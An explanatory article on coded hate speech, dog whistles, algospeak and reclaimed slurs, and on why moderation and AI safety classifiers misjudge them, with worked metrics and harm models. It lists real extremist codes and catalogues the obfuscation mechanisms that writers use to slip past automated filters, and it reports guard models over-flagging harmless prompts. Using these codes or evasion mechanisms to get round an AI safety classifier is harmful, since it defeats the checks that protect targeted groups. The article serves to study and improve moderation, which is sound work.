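# Coded Meaning and Audience-Dependent Harm in Content Moderation and AI Safety Classifiers

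## What coded expressions are and what safety classifiers do

A coded expression is a word, number, emoji, image or phrase with an ordinary meaning for most people and a further meaning for those who know the code. Extremists use coded expressions to attack a group without naming it. People living under censorship and members of marginalised groups use them to talk safely. Social media platforms and AI companies screen content with safety classifiers, which are models that score a post, or a request to an AI system, for harm. The platform or company then applies a rule based on the score. Coded expressions are hard for these models to score because the harm is often audience-dependent, meaning that whether it occurs and how large it is depend on who receives the message and what they know.

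### One speech, several readings

In July 2019 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, spoke at a conference of nationalist thinkers in Washington. The prepared text, *Senator Josh Hawley’s Speech at the National Conservatism Conference* (2019), describes an upper class that lives in the United States but is loyal first to "the global community", and calls for an end to "the cosmopolitan experiment". A reader who knows only the dictionary sense of "cosmopolitan" takes this as an attack on worldly, well-connected rich people. Much of the speech fits that reading, since Hawley discusses trade, flat wages and declining small towns at length.

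A reader who knows the word's history has more information for interpreting it. *Cosmopolitan elite*, an entry in the American Jewish Committee's (AJC) glossary of antisemitic language, recounts how the Soviet state under Stalin accused Jews of being "rootless cosmopolitans" and arrested and tortured them. AJC regards "cosmopolitan elite" as a present-day far-right code for Jews and liberals whom the speaker thinks disloyal. Critics heard that charge of disloyalty in Hawley's speech, according to *Senator’s speech on ‘cosmopolitan elites’*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found nothing "outwardly anti-Semitic" in the speech but warned that some of the phrasing might resonate with extremists. Hawley replied that the "liberal language police" had lost their minds and that he was using the word as the philosopher Martha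 Nussbaum does.

Nussbaum told JTA that cosmopolitanism was a "noble but flawed ideal" and that people had often attached the label to Jews to imply disloyalty, but she declined to say anything specific about the speech. A person can therefore know both meanings of a term without committing to either.

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, use the same speech to explain the mechanism. The speaker sends a message and also signals who they are. The in-group, the people who know the code, picks up both and infers the coded meaning ("Jewish"), while the out-group, the people who don't know it, takes the message literally. The literal meaning also gives the speaker plausible deniability, because they can credibly claim to have intended only the innocent meaning. The in-group includes everyone who knows the code, whether or not they approve of it, so a Jewish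 reader who recognises the slur belongs to it along with the antisemite and the researcher.

### Who the code is for

Coded expressions differ in whom the speaker wants to reach and whom the speaker wants to exclude. A dog whistle sends a message to an in-group while seeming harmless to everyone else. Under Witten's definition in *The definition and typological model of a dogwhistle*, both interpretations must be plausible, and at least some of a mixed audience must be unaware of the second. The message is often hostile, but it doesn't have to be. Mendelsohn and colleagues note, for example, that the phrase "wonder-working power" in a political speech signals to Evangelical Christians that the speaker is one of them.

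Their glossary of 340 English-language dog whistles, mostly from the United States, labels each by register (political speech or internet slang), by the persona it signals (antisemitic, transphobic, racist and so on) and by what the code adds to the sentence. Some expressions, such as symbols, names that members use for themselves and allusions to the group's culture, only add information about the speaker. Others change the sentence's meaning, either by naming a concept, such as the policy slogan "law and order" or the "New World Order" of conspiracy theory, or by standing in for the name of a target group. "Cosmopolitan" stands in for "Jewish" through a stereotype, and George Soros's name does so because antisemites treat him as representing all Jews. Other substitutes have only an arbitrary or phonetic link to the group. Arbitrary substitutes are harder to detect because readers can't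 work them out from context, as someone who knows the stereotype might with "cosmopolitan".

The glossary's makers acknowledge that it can only include a term or leave it out, although most of its terms, such as "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve", have literal uses that may well be more common than the coded ones. AJC uses its headings to address this, explaining *why* some terms are antisemitic and *when* others become so.

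In-group slang is meant for a particular audience but need not be meant to deceive anyone. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang validated by community members, includes a word that most English speakers know as a misogynistic slur and that queer speakers also use to mean "very good". Such slang overlaps with reclaimed terms, which are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud sense. Outsiders know these slurs but may not know who is speaking to whom. The annotation guide in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) distinguishes pride reclamation, in which speakers present the word as an acceptable name for the group, from insular reclamation, in which members use the word to express camaraderie but present it as an unacceptable name for the group. The guide also has separate labels for discussing a slur and for responding to someone else's abuse.

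Algospeak consists of substitute words or symbols that writers use to hide their meaning from automated moderation software. Human readers usually understand it easily. Reuters' *Algospeak*, an interview with the linguist Adam Aleksic, gives the example of "unalive", which TikTok users write because the platform suppresses "kill". Aleksic adds that children now write school essays about Hamlet contemplating "unaliving" himself, so the word has spread beyond its original purpose. Algospeak can also be hostile. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) use the term "toxic algospeak" for coded language that conveys harm while evading detection.

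Memes can fall into any of these categories. A meme usually pairs a picture with a caption, and the coded meaning may be in the picture, in the caption, or only in the combination. The cartoon character Pepe the Frog has an entry in AJC's glossary, although many people who share the frog intend no coded meaning.

Implicit hate, which is hostility towards a group expressed without slurs or open statements, is a wider category than the dog whistle. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives the example "Someone of your background must find this task challenging". Any competent reader can infer the insult without having to learn a code.

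Coded language can also be sorted by how it conceals meaning. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) proposes 11 classes of mechanism with 33 subdivisions, deliberately leaving out topic and motive. Writers may respell a word ("coc@!ne"), replace it with one that sounds similar, shorten it, apply a cipher, describe the thing indirectly, or switch to emoji or another language. They may also use an unaltered word to which a community has given a new meaning, which the taxonomy calls conventional sign reassignment. Two annotators marked 1,737 coded expressions in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and 257 of the expressions (14.8%) combined two or more mechanisms.

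"Cosmopolitan" seems to fit best under sign reassignment, which is hard for software to detect because a reassigned word looks exactly like the same word in an innocent text, whereas a respelling leaves a trace to look for. Firoozfar and colleagues state that finding a mechanism does not reveal why someone used it or whether it does harm, and they conclude that detection of this kind cannot justify automatic enforcement.

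### From content to action

The oldest kind of filter is the keyword list, which software uses to find certain strings and act on any match, without computing a score. Lists can miss a term written in another form. Firoozfar and colleagues show a TikTok search for "pornstar" that returns no results, alongside a post that expresses the same term in three emoji. Lists also cannot separate two senses of one word. When Mendelsohn and colleagues searched a century of US congressional speeches for racial dog whistles by matching glossary terms, they counted both literal and covert uses. This is acceptable for tracing a historical trend, but a match alone would be a poor basis for punishing a speaker.

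A trained classifier replaces the list with a learned score. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the model learns what the unsafe ones have in common. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from the labels. So if the annotators did not know a code, the training data present it as harmless.

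The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores each comment from 0 to 1. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make someone leave the conversation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. It closes after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

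A score does nothing until somebody sets a threshold. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the documentation for a commenting tool called Talk, describes a complete path from content to action:

1. A reader submits a comment, and Perspective returns a toxicity score.
2. If the score exceeds the threshold (0.8 by default), the tool warns the commenter and offers a chance to rewrite.
3. If the new version scores below the threshold, it appears normally.
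4. If it still scores above, the tool holds it back until a human moderator accepts or rejects it.

Meta divides the work similarly. Its *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. The company can therefore change what stays online without changing the model. Mark Zuckerberg announced such a change in January 2025, saying Meta would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence" before removing content (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).

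A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that a comment has an 80% chance of being toxic, although Coral's documentation calls the score a probability. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Jigsaw for normalising the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real forum, and researchers for often choosing their thresholds ad hoc.

AI companies use similar systems around chatbots. A guard model is a language model trained to classify the inputs or outputs of another AI system as safe or unsafe. The prompt template in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) gives the guard a list of unsafe categories and a conversation, and instructs it to answer "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories violated. One version of the template is for the user's latest message and another is for the chatbot's reply. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes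 a system that discards the reply and returns a fixed refusal after an unsafe verdict. A chatbot can also refuse without a guard, because developers train the model itself to decline some requests.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a safety system for chatbots that work in Bangla, publishes its thresholds, so one can follow a decision through. Its classifier assigns a prompt $x$ a probability of being unsafe, $s_u(x)$, and an uncertainty $q(x)$, which is one minus the highest probability that it gives to any label. The rule is then:

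$$a(x) = \begin{cases} \text{refuse} & \text{if } s_u(x) \ge 0.43 \\ \text{review} & \text{otherwise, if } q(x) \ge 0.45 \\ \text{allow} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a prompt scores 0.40 for unsafe and 0.60 for safe. The system allows it because the unsafe score is below 0.43 and the uncertainty is 0.40. The developers also keep a stricter setting for deployment, with a refusal threshold of 0.35, under which the system refuses the same prompt.

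Newer systems can take the written policy as an input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does this each time it classifies something, so a developer could in principle add a newly discovered code by editing the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled samples can still outperform it, and that it is too slow and expensive to run on everything. For some domains, the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its internal reasoning model will review, so a code that the small classifiers miss never reaches the more capable model. Meta states in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its newer systems understand changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. The results it reports concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, so they provide little evidence of how well these systems detect coded hate.

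Moderating a post and refusing a request are different decisions, even when the classifiers are similar. A post already has an author, an audience and perhaps a target, and a platform can hide it, limit its reach or restore it later. When a user makes a request, the text that might hurt someone does not exist yet. The decision has to come within seconds and depends on a guess about what the user will do with the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot what "cosmopolitan" means in far-right posts probably has a good reason for wanting to understand the code, and a refusal leaves that person among those who don't.

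### Counting the errors

To evaluate a classifier, researchers compare its verdicts with labels that people have assigned. A false positive is harmless content that the classifier flags, and a false negative is harmful content that it lets through. Take an invented test of 1,000 posts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
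| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The definitions of the first four measures below follow Ofcom's *Annexes 11-14*, a set of proposals from the UK communications regulator.

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are really harmful: 80/125, or 64%.
- Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags: 80/100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags: 45/900, or 5%.
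- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × (0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71.
- AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one, as Google's *Classification* defines it. A perfect model gets 1.0 and random guessing gets 0.5. It does not depend on a threshold, and it cannot be worked out from the table, which records verdicts and not scores.

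Precision depends heavily on how rare the harm is. If the 100 harmful posts were among 10,000 posts instead of 1,000, with the same recall and false-positive rate, the classifier would still catch 80 of them but would also flag 495 harmless posts. Precision would drop from 64% to about 14%. Ofcom expects real services to contain mostly benign material and says that its test data may include a larger share of harmful items. For a word like "bankers", where the coded use is probably a small fraction of all uses, a classifier that does well in testing could therefore produce mostly false alarms on a real service.

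A high F1 score can also hide a high false-positive rate on some kinds of prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model WildGuard has an overall F1 of 84.83 out of 100, almost level with the best model's 84.91. Yet it wrongly flags about 23% of a set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

All of these measures assume that each item has one correct label and that the classifier receives enough information to find it. Both assumptions are doubtful for coded expressions. The sentence "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment" could appear on an antisemitic forum or in an essay about trade policy. A classifier that receives only the text must give both uses the same score, so it can rank them no better than chance, and any threshold flags both or neither. Hartmann and colleagues criticize Perspective on this point more generally, writing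 that its definition of toxicity "mistakes a reader-dependent phenomenon for a property of the text". A more capable model with the same input can only choose the more likely reading, which for most such words is the innocent one. Hawley's speech is even harder to label, because both readings apply to a single utterance made to a mixed audience, and readers disagree about which label would be correct.

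## How one message can mean different things to different audiences, and whom it harms

Hawley's critics and defenders took different messages from the same sentences. Philosophers and linguists explain this in several ways, and they disagree about whether the speaker has to intend the second message and whether the audience has to notice it. The phrase "inner city" is useful for comparing these explanations because researchers have run experiments on it. It literally means the central districts of a large city, but many Americans associate it with poor Black neighbourhoods.

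### Three accounts of "inner city"

The political scientists Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley asked people whether they would rather spend public money on new prisons or on antipoverty programmes. The question said the prisons were for "violent criminals" for one randomly chosen group and "violent inner city criminals" for another. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, reports that people's racial attitudes were related to their answers only when the question included "inner city". In that group, people who held negative stereotypes of Black people and thought the justice system racially fair leaned towards prisons, while people with the opposite views leaned away from them.

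Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, concludes that "inner city" works on listeners without their noticing, unlike a secret code. She first called these two kinds of dog whistle "covert" and "overt", but in *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024) she uses the clearer names "covert effect" and "overt code". An overt-code dog whistle carries a message that the speaker wants some listeners to recognise. For example, neo-Nazis write "88" for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. A covert-effect dog whistle makes listeners apply attitudes they already hold to a question that those attitudes would not otherwise have affected. Nobody needs to know a code, so the usual split between in-group and out-group doesn't really apply.

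Saul's main example is an advertisement from George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign. It was about William Horton, a prisoner who attacked a couple while on temporary release in Massachusetts, where Bush's opponent Michael Dukakis was governor. The advertisement never mentioned race but showed a photograph of Horton, who is Black. According to the political scientist Tali Mendelberg, greater exposure to it made racially resentful voters more likely to favour Bush, but did not make anyone more resentful. (Surveys measure racial resentment by asking, for example, whether Black people would do as well as whites if they tried harder.) After the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist, the link between resentment and voting began to weaken. Mendelberg thinks this happened because people who don't want to think of themselves as racist correct for a racial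 appeal when they notice one. Too many things influence voters during a campaign for this case to prove her explanation, but she found the same pattern in experiments, where resentment predicted policy preferences after an implicitly racial advertisement but not after an explicitly racial one.

Either kind of dog whistle can also be unintentional, as when someone repeats the words or images unwittingly and they have the same effect. Saul's examples fill all four combinations:

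| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| Overt code | George W. Bush says "wonder-working power", which evangelicals know as a phrase about Christ | A rival (in an invented case) copies Bush's attacks on *Dred Scott*, an 1857 pro-slavery ruling, unaware that they signal opposition to abortion |
| Covert effect | The 1988 Bush campaign runs the Horton advertisement | Reporters replay it in stories about negative campaigning |

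Reporters' repetitions of the advertisement mattered a great deal, because the campaign had shown it only briefly and in a small area. Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles" and does not hold the amplifiers responsible for the original.

Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, denies that "inner city" has any hidden meaning. On his account, listeners supply the racial content themselves:

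1. A politician says that a food stamp programme will mainly benefit inner-city Americans.
2. A listener already believes that mostly poor African Americans live in inner cities.
3. The listener infers, perhaps unconsciously, that the programme will mainly benefit poor African Americans.

The politician need not have intended step 3 or even know that people believe step 2. The listener has deniability too, and can oppose the programme because of step 3 while saying, sincerely or not, that the urban poor already get enough help. Khoo makes a similar point about "illegal immigrant". A Canadian can be an illegal immigrant, so the phrase can't mean "Latin American", even if listeners infer that.

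Khoo holds this view provisionally, because simple association might produce the same results. Perhaps "inner city" just brings race to mind, without any inference or belief about who lives there. He suggests testing this with a politician who complains that colleagues "like to talk about the 'inner city'" to scare voters. Only the association theory predicts a racial effect in that case. If that theory is right, people who quote a code to condemn it could trigger the reaction they are warning about.

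The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready propose that listeners first recognise what sort of person uses a phrase, then work out what such a person would mean by it. Mendelsohn and colleagues' explanation of "cosmopolitan" follows this account.

An experiment by Ismail White, published in 2007 and described by Khoo, helps to choose between the three for "inner city". Participants read an invented news story about two congressmen debating welfare. The Democrat called food stamps a safety net for "African American", "inner city", "poor" or just "American" families, depending on the version. Racial prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of white participants' opposition to the programme only in the "inner city" version. In that version, all else equal, the most resentful whites were less than half as supportive of more spending as the least resentful.

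The congressman who said "inner city" was defending food stamps, so listeners would have had little reason to take him for a racist and interpret his words accordingly. Henderson and McCready's account therefore fits this result poorly, while Khoo's inference and Saul's covert effect fit it well. The reverse is true of "88". Only convention links the number to Hitler, so it is hard to argue that it has no coded meaning, and knowing who tends to write it is most of what a reader needs. The three accounts probably describe different phenomena that share a name.

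### When a hidden signal pays

An open signal reaches more allies than a hidden one, so a speaker needs a reason to hide a signal. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) presents a mathematical model of this choice. This section uses "hidden" and "open" because the paper's "covert" signals correspond to Saul's *overt* code, which the intended audience recognises.

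In the model, any two people are similar with probability $s$. A fraction $R$ of the population receives an open signal and learns whether the sender is like them. A hidden signal reaches only a smaller fraction $r$ of similar people, and dissimilar people don't notice it at all. Receivers then like the sender, dislike the sender or stay neutral. What happens next depends on the setting:

- Where people choose their partners, the payoff depends on finding someone similar. Open signals do better because they sort people more accurately.
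- Where people must work with whoever is there, each person who dislikes the sender imposes a cost. Hidden signals do better because they make fewer enemies, provided that enough receivers stay neutral towards someone who has signalled nothing.

That last condition has an exact form. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a receiver dislikes a person by default. When people can't choose their partners, hidden signals pay as long as $\alpha$ stays below

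$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1-s}{1-\frac{r}{R}s}$$

If 10% of people are similar and a hidden signal is a quarter as easy to receive as an open one, the threshold is 0.92, so hiding is worthwhile unless nearly everyone is hostile to strangers. If 80% are similar, the threshold falls to 0.25. Hidden signals therefore suit mixed groups where enemies can do a lot of harm. They also have to be hard to receive, because if every ally reliably noticed them, silence would expose anyone who sent none.

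People can send coded messages without bad intentions. Smaldino and colleagues think humour may be a much more common hidden signal than the dog whistle, and the theory applies equally to gay people or dissidents looking for one another.

van der Does, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, tested the theory with political tweets. They simplified the model to an audience of $n$ people, of whom a share $d$ are political opponents. Each ally who recognises the signal brings a benefit $b$, and each opponent who recognises it a cost $c$. With a baseline payment $w_0$, the expected payoffs are:

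$$W_{\text{open}} = w_0 + R\,[(1-d)nb - dnc]$$

$$W_{\text{hidden}} = w_0 + r_I(1-d)nb - r_O\,dnc$$

Here $r_I$ and $r_O$ are the chances that allies and opponents pick up the hidden signal. Setting the two payoffs equal shows that hiding pays when

$$\frac{d}{1-d} > \frac{(R-r_I)\,b}{(R-r_O)\,c}$$

Van der Does and colleagues estimated $R$ at 0.8, $r_I$ at 0.6 and $r_O$ at 0.5 from their data. If a like earns one cent and a dislike costs one cent, a hidden signal does better on average than an open one once opponents make up more than 40% of the audience. If a dislike costs only half a cent, the threshold rises to about 57%. When nine of ten audience members are opponents and a dislike costs one cent, an open signal loses 6.4 cents on average and a hidden one loses 3.9.

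The researchers had people from different political groups guess the politics of each tweet's author and report how the tweet made them feel. They classified the tweets on which allies and opponents differed most as hidden signals. In the experiment, 481 politically engaged Americans chose which tweets to share with an audience of ten. They shared about 0.73 more hidden-signal tweets per round (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.99) when the number of opponents rose from one to nine. This happened when the opponents came from the other side of politics, but not when they were more radical or more moderate members of the participant's own side.

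The estimate for $r_O$ may be the most useful result for moderation. Opponents in this experiment disliked tweets with hidden signals about half the time, whereas the 2018 model assumed that outsiders never notice such signals. These were ordinary political tweets, so the figure may not apply to neo-Nazi number codes, but it suggests that many codes are only partly hidden.

### Who responds to coded appeals

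Bethany Albertson's 2015 research on religious appeals compared open religious language, coded religious language and a similar message with no religious language. Both the open and the coded versions persuaded religious listeners. The open version did not persuade other listeners, but the coded version persuaded them as much as the message without religious language did. The code let the speaker appeal to one audience without putting off the other, as the signalling models predict.

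Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer's 2019 study looked at racial appeals to white Americans. One group of participants read political statements with subtle racial cues, such as "inner city". Another read openly racist statements about food stamps from the American Freedom Party, according to a press account carried by Brown University (2019). The control group read a senator's complaints about "global warming alarmists". The results supported Mendelberg's account of coded appeals, under which the subtle statements should strengthen the link between racial resentment and opposition to welfare, but the openly racist ones should not.

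Writing about the study for Talking Points Memo, Wetts reported that across two experiments, on welfare and gun control, coded messages were most effective with white liberals whose racial resentment was above average. One possible reason is that resentful conservatives already opposed welfare, so the messages could shift their views less. Resentful liberals also seem the most likely to reject an openly racist argument, so hiding the racism would make the most difference to them.

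It is now less certain that politicians need to conceal racist messages. Anspach (2021), in *Trumping the Equality Norm*, found signs that the norm of racial equality, which was supposed to deter openly racist rhetoric, had weakened in the Trump era. Saul had expected recognisable racial codes to fail with voters who reject open racism, but writes that she was no longer convinced after Trump's rise. If open statements do a politician less harm, the signalling models predict fewer hidden ones.

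### Four routes to harm

Coded messages can do harm in at least four ways. They can help members of a hostile group coordinate and recruit, threaten targets who recognise the coded meaning, influence the judgments of viewers who don't notice it, and make an idea seem normal through repetition. The evidence is stronger for some of these harms than for others.

For coordination and recruitment, researchers have good evidence that groups use and teach codes. *Hidden in plain sight* (Weinberg, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines two Reddit forums devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abductors. Reddit banned both forums in 2018. The team compiled 892 explicit and 278 implicit antisemitic terms and mapped which ones occurred together. UC Irvine's *Multi-university study maps link between explicit and implicit antisemitic content* (2025) reports that fewer than 7% of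 the forums' 34,500 users posted explicitly antisemitic content, and nearly all of those also used implicit terms. Another 28% used only implicit terms. Explicit and implicit terms often appeared in the same post or even the same sentence, so a newcomer could learn the code from a few blunt posters. The 28% may overstate the share of antisemites, because some users could have written a listed term innocently or repeated it without knowing what it meant.

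On TikTok, users can teach the codes more directly. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes a study of the comments under one Daily Mail video of Elon Musk's speech and disputed arm gesture at events for Trump's inauguration. Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe sorted comments by hand and found far-right emojis, numbers and symbols, as well as users explaining how to use the codes correctly. They chose the video for its popularity (it had 70 million views), so the study can't be used to estimate how common such comments are on TikTok. Neither study establishes how many people the codes drew into a movement. *Coded Hate*, the Anti-Defamation League's list of such codes, notes that some of this content is meant to reinforce antisemitism among people who already share it.

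The case for harm to targets who recognise a code is intuitively strong, but the experiments above mostly measured white participants' opinions on policy, and they reveal little about how a Black reader takes "inner city". Saul offers a personal example. In 2012 the British politician Jeremy Corbyn tweeted support for an artist whose mural, which faced removal, showed hook-nosed bankers. Saul, who is half-Jewish, thought at first that nobody could miss the antisemitism. Many of her British friends did miss it, and were sceptical when she pointed it out. A target in that position has to deal with the insult and then with people who doubt it is there. The episode also left Saul unsure whether Corbyn had recognised the imagery. Quaranto, in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, observes that critics of phrases like "law and order" often infer a racist intention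 from the words alone, and the mural shows how shaky that inference can be. (Whether moderators should act on intention or on effect is a separate question.)

Effects on viewers who do not notice the coded message have the best experimental support. Besides the "inner city" studies, Saul describes an experiment in which Nicholas Valentino and colleagues showed people versions of a George W. Bush advertisement that attacked "wasteful" government spending. Racial resentment had little influence on candidate preference among people who saw a non-political advertisement, but it had more among those who saw the Bush advertisement, even when the pictures showed only things like medical files and the Statue of Liberty. This link disappeared when the pictures contradicted the stereotype by showing Black families while the narrator praised hard-working ones.

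The effect may extend to the anti-elite language that Hawley used. In *Populism as Dog Whistle Politics*, Bonikowski and Zhang ran survey experiments with text based on political speeches and found that populist appeals can activate hostility towards minority groups. They attribute this to politicians' habit of combining attacks on elites with ethnic nationalism, so that one now brings the other to mind. If they are right, a speaker who means only "rich people" can still activate that hostility. All of these studies took place in the United States, though, and they mostly measured survey responses. They also show messages activating existing attitudes more than changing them, so "persuasion" may be too strong a word.

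Normalisation is plausible but much harder to demonstrate. Fus Holmedal (2026) argues that plausible deniability helps manipulative speech spread and seem more acceptable. Jeffrey Kopstein, one of the political scientists behind the QAnon study, warns that coded antisemitism can lead to desensitisation and then to open contempt, but the study's figures cover who used which terms, not desensitisation. Anspach's finding is consistent with normalisation, since a norm apparently weakened, but it doesn't show that codes were the cause. Years of openly hostile rhetoric from prominent politicians would be an obvious alternative explanation.

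### An illustrative harm formula

A simple formula makes the dependence on audience concrete. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured the quantities in it:

$$H = \sum_g N_g \, p_g \, h_g$$

For each audience group $g$, $N_g$ is the number of viewers, $p_g$ is the chance that a viewer decodes the message, and $h_g$ is the harm per decoded view in arbitrary units.

Saul reports that Austrian Nazis post pictures of egg dumplings, Hitler's favourite dish, on his birthday, and that an Austrian policeman went to prison for doing so. Suppose that one such picture reaches 10,000 followers of a recipe page and 200 members of a Jewish community group in Vienna:

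| Audience | Viewers | Chance of decoding | Harm per decoded view | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe page | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Community group | 200 | 0.60 | 5 | 600 |
| Total | 10,200 | | | 700 |

The community group makes up about 2% of the viewers and accounts for 86% of the harm. If the same picture had reached only the recipe page, the total harm would have been 100. If a commenter then explained the code and a tenth of the recipe page's followers came to understand it, that page's figure would rise from 100 to 1,000. The new figure seems too high, because understanding the code can be harmless or even useful for some viewers, such as followers who would be glad of the warning.

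The formula also assigns no harm to viewers who never decode the message. That is reasonable for dumplings and wrong for "inner city". A second term can correct this, with $u_g$ as the harm per undecoded view:

$$H = \sum_g N_g \, [\,p_g h_g + (1-p_g)\,u_g\,]$$

If a campaign advertisement has the same audiences and values, but $u_g$ is only 0.05 for everyone, the 9,980 viewers who notice nothing add 499 units, and the total rises from 700 to 1,199. Explaining a code also moves the two terms in opposite directions. It raises the number of people who feel threatened by the code or learn to use it, and if Mendelberg is right about the Horton advertisement, it lowers the number whom the code sways without their noticing.

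The formula's other omissions are harder to fix. Adding up views treats them as independent, but ten extremists who recognise one another in a comment section can do things that ten isolated ones can't, and the hundredth exposure to an idea may not have the same effect as the first. Some victims are not viewers. A new recruit may attack someone who never saw the post, and QAnon followers harmed the charity Save the Children by turning its name into a slogan. The formula also omits mistaken decoding, as when a viewer sees a coded message in the "88" on a sweatshirt that only marks the year the wearer graduated.

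## Why the text alone is not enough to judge a coded message

A passer-by who sees "88" on a sweatshirt can look at the wearer for clues to whether it is a graduation year or a neo-Nazi code. A safety classifier that receives only the characters "88" has to treat both uses the same way. The best result any such classifier can achieve follows arithmetically from how often people use the text in each sense.

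### A limit that no text-only rule can beat

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, imagine a 13-year-old receiving the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" from two different people. The same words are a known grooming tactic when an unknown adult sends them, but innocent when the child's older sibling sends them about a surprise present.

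Suppose that a share $p$ of the posts with some identical text are harmful, and that a rule flags this text with probability $q$. The rule errs when it lets a harmful post through or flags a harmless one, so its error rate is

$$E(q) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + (1-2p)q$$

This error rate is a straight line in $q$, so its lowest point is at one end. Flagging nothing gives an error rate of $p$, and flagging everything gives $1-p$. No rule that uses only the text can have an error rate below the smaller of the two. If 30% of the posts are harmful, the best text-only rule flags no posts and is wrong 30% of the time. Flagging half the posts at random would be wrong 50% of the time.

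The limit is the same for a keyword list, for the most capable language model and for a human moderator who receives only the text. More training data can improve a model's estimate of $p$, but it can't lower the limit. For a whole platform, the lowest possible error rate is

$$E_{\min} = \sum_x P(x)\,\min(p_x,\,1-p_x)$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of posts with text $x$ and $p_x$ is the chance that a post with that text is harmful. Numbers, emoji and short slogans are likely to come off worst in this sum. A long post usually contains other clues that push $p_x$ towards 0 or 1.

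So far both kinds of error count equally, but a platform may want to weight them differently. If missing one harmful post is as bad as $k$ wrongful flags, the best rule is to flag a text whenever $p$ is above $1/(1+k)$. With $k=9$, the classifier flags a text when more than 10% of the posts containing it are harmful. This shifts errors onto people whose harmless posts are flagged, with up to nine wrongful flags for each harmful post caught. To lower the minimum error rate itself, the classifier needs information that separates the two groups, such as who is writing to whom, and collecting this has drawbacks.

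*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* measured how judgments of a post change when only its author changes. Annotators judged 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that their own community had reclaimed. They said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. Perspective API gave each post a single identity-attack score. For posts containing the n-word, that score differed from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported by an average of 0.14 when they imagined an outsider and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. Perspective scored every post containing the word at 0.40 or higher.

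Its scores therefore fitted one assumption about the author but fitted the other badly. For the misogynistic slur, which is now common in ordinary speech, the fit was slightly better when annotators imagined a woman writing (0.18 against 0.22). Only 21 people, recruited through networks for AI researchers, completed the annotation, so the exact figures may not carry over to other users. But a single score can't match two different answers, whatever the sample size.

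### When the coded use is rare

The same classifier can be useful on one site and nearly useless on another. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the coded uses of a hypothetical word and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent ones. It must be getting some information from the surrounding words, because it couldn't tell coded uses from innocent ones if the posts were identical. On a large general platform where 2% of a million uses are coded, only about 14% of the uses it flags would be coded. On a small extremist forum where 60% of 10,000 uses are coded, about 92% would be.

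| | General platform | Extremist forum |
|---|---|---|
| Coded uses | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Innocent uses | 980,000 | 4,000 |
| Coded uses flagged | 16,000 | 4,800 |
| Innocent uses flagged | 98,000 | 400 |
| Precision | 14% | 92% |
| Total errors | 102,000 | 1,600 |

If $\pi$ is the share of uses that are coded, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

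On the general platform, flagging nothing would produce only 20,000 errors, about a fifth as many as the classifier makes. The classifier catches 16,000 coded uses but also makes 98,000 wrongful flags, so using it still makes sense if missing a coded use is more than about six times as bad as a wrongful flag. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6% for half of its flags to be right. On the forum, the classifier clearly helps because it makes fewer errors than flagging everything (4,000) or flagging nothing (6,000).

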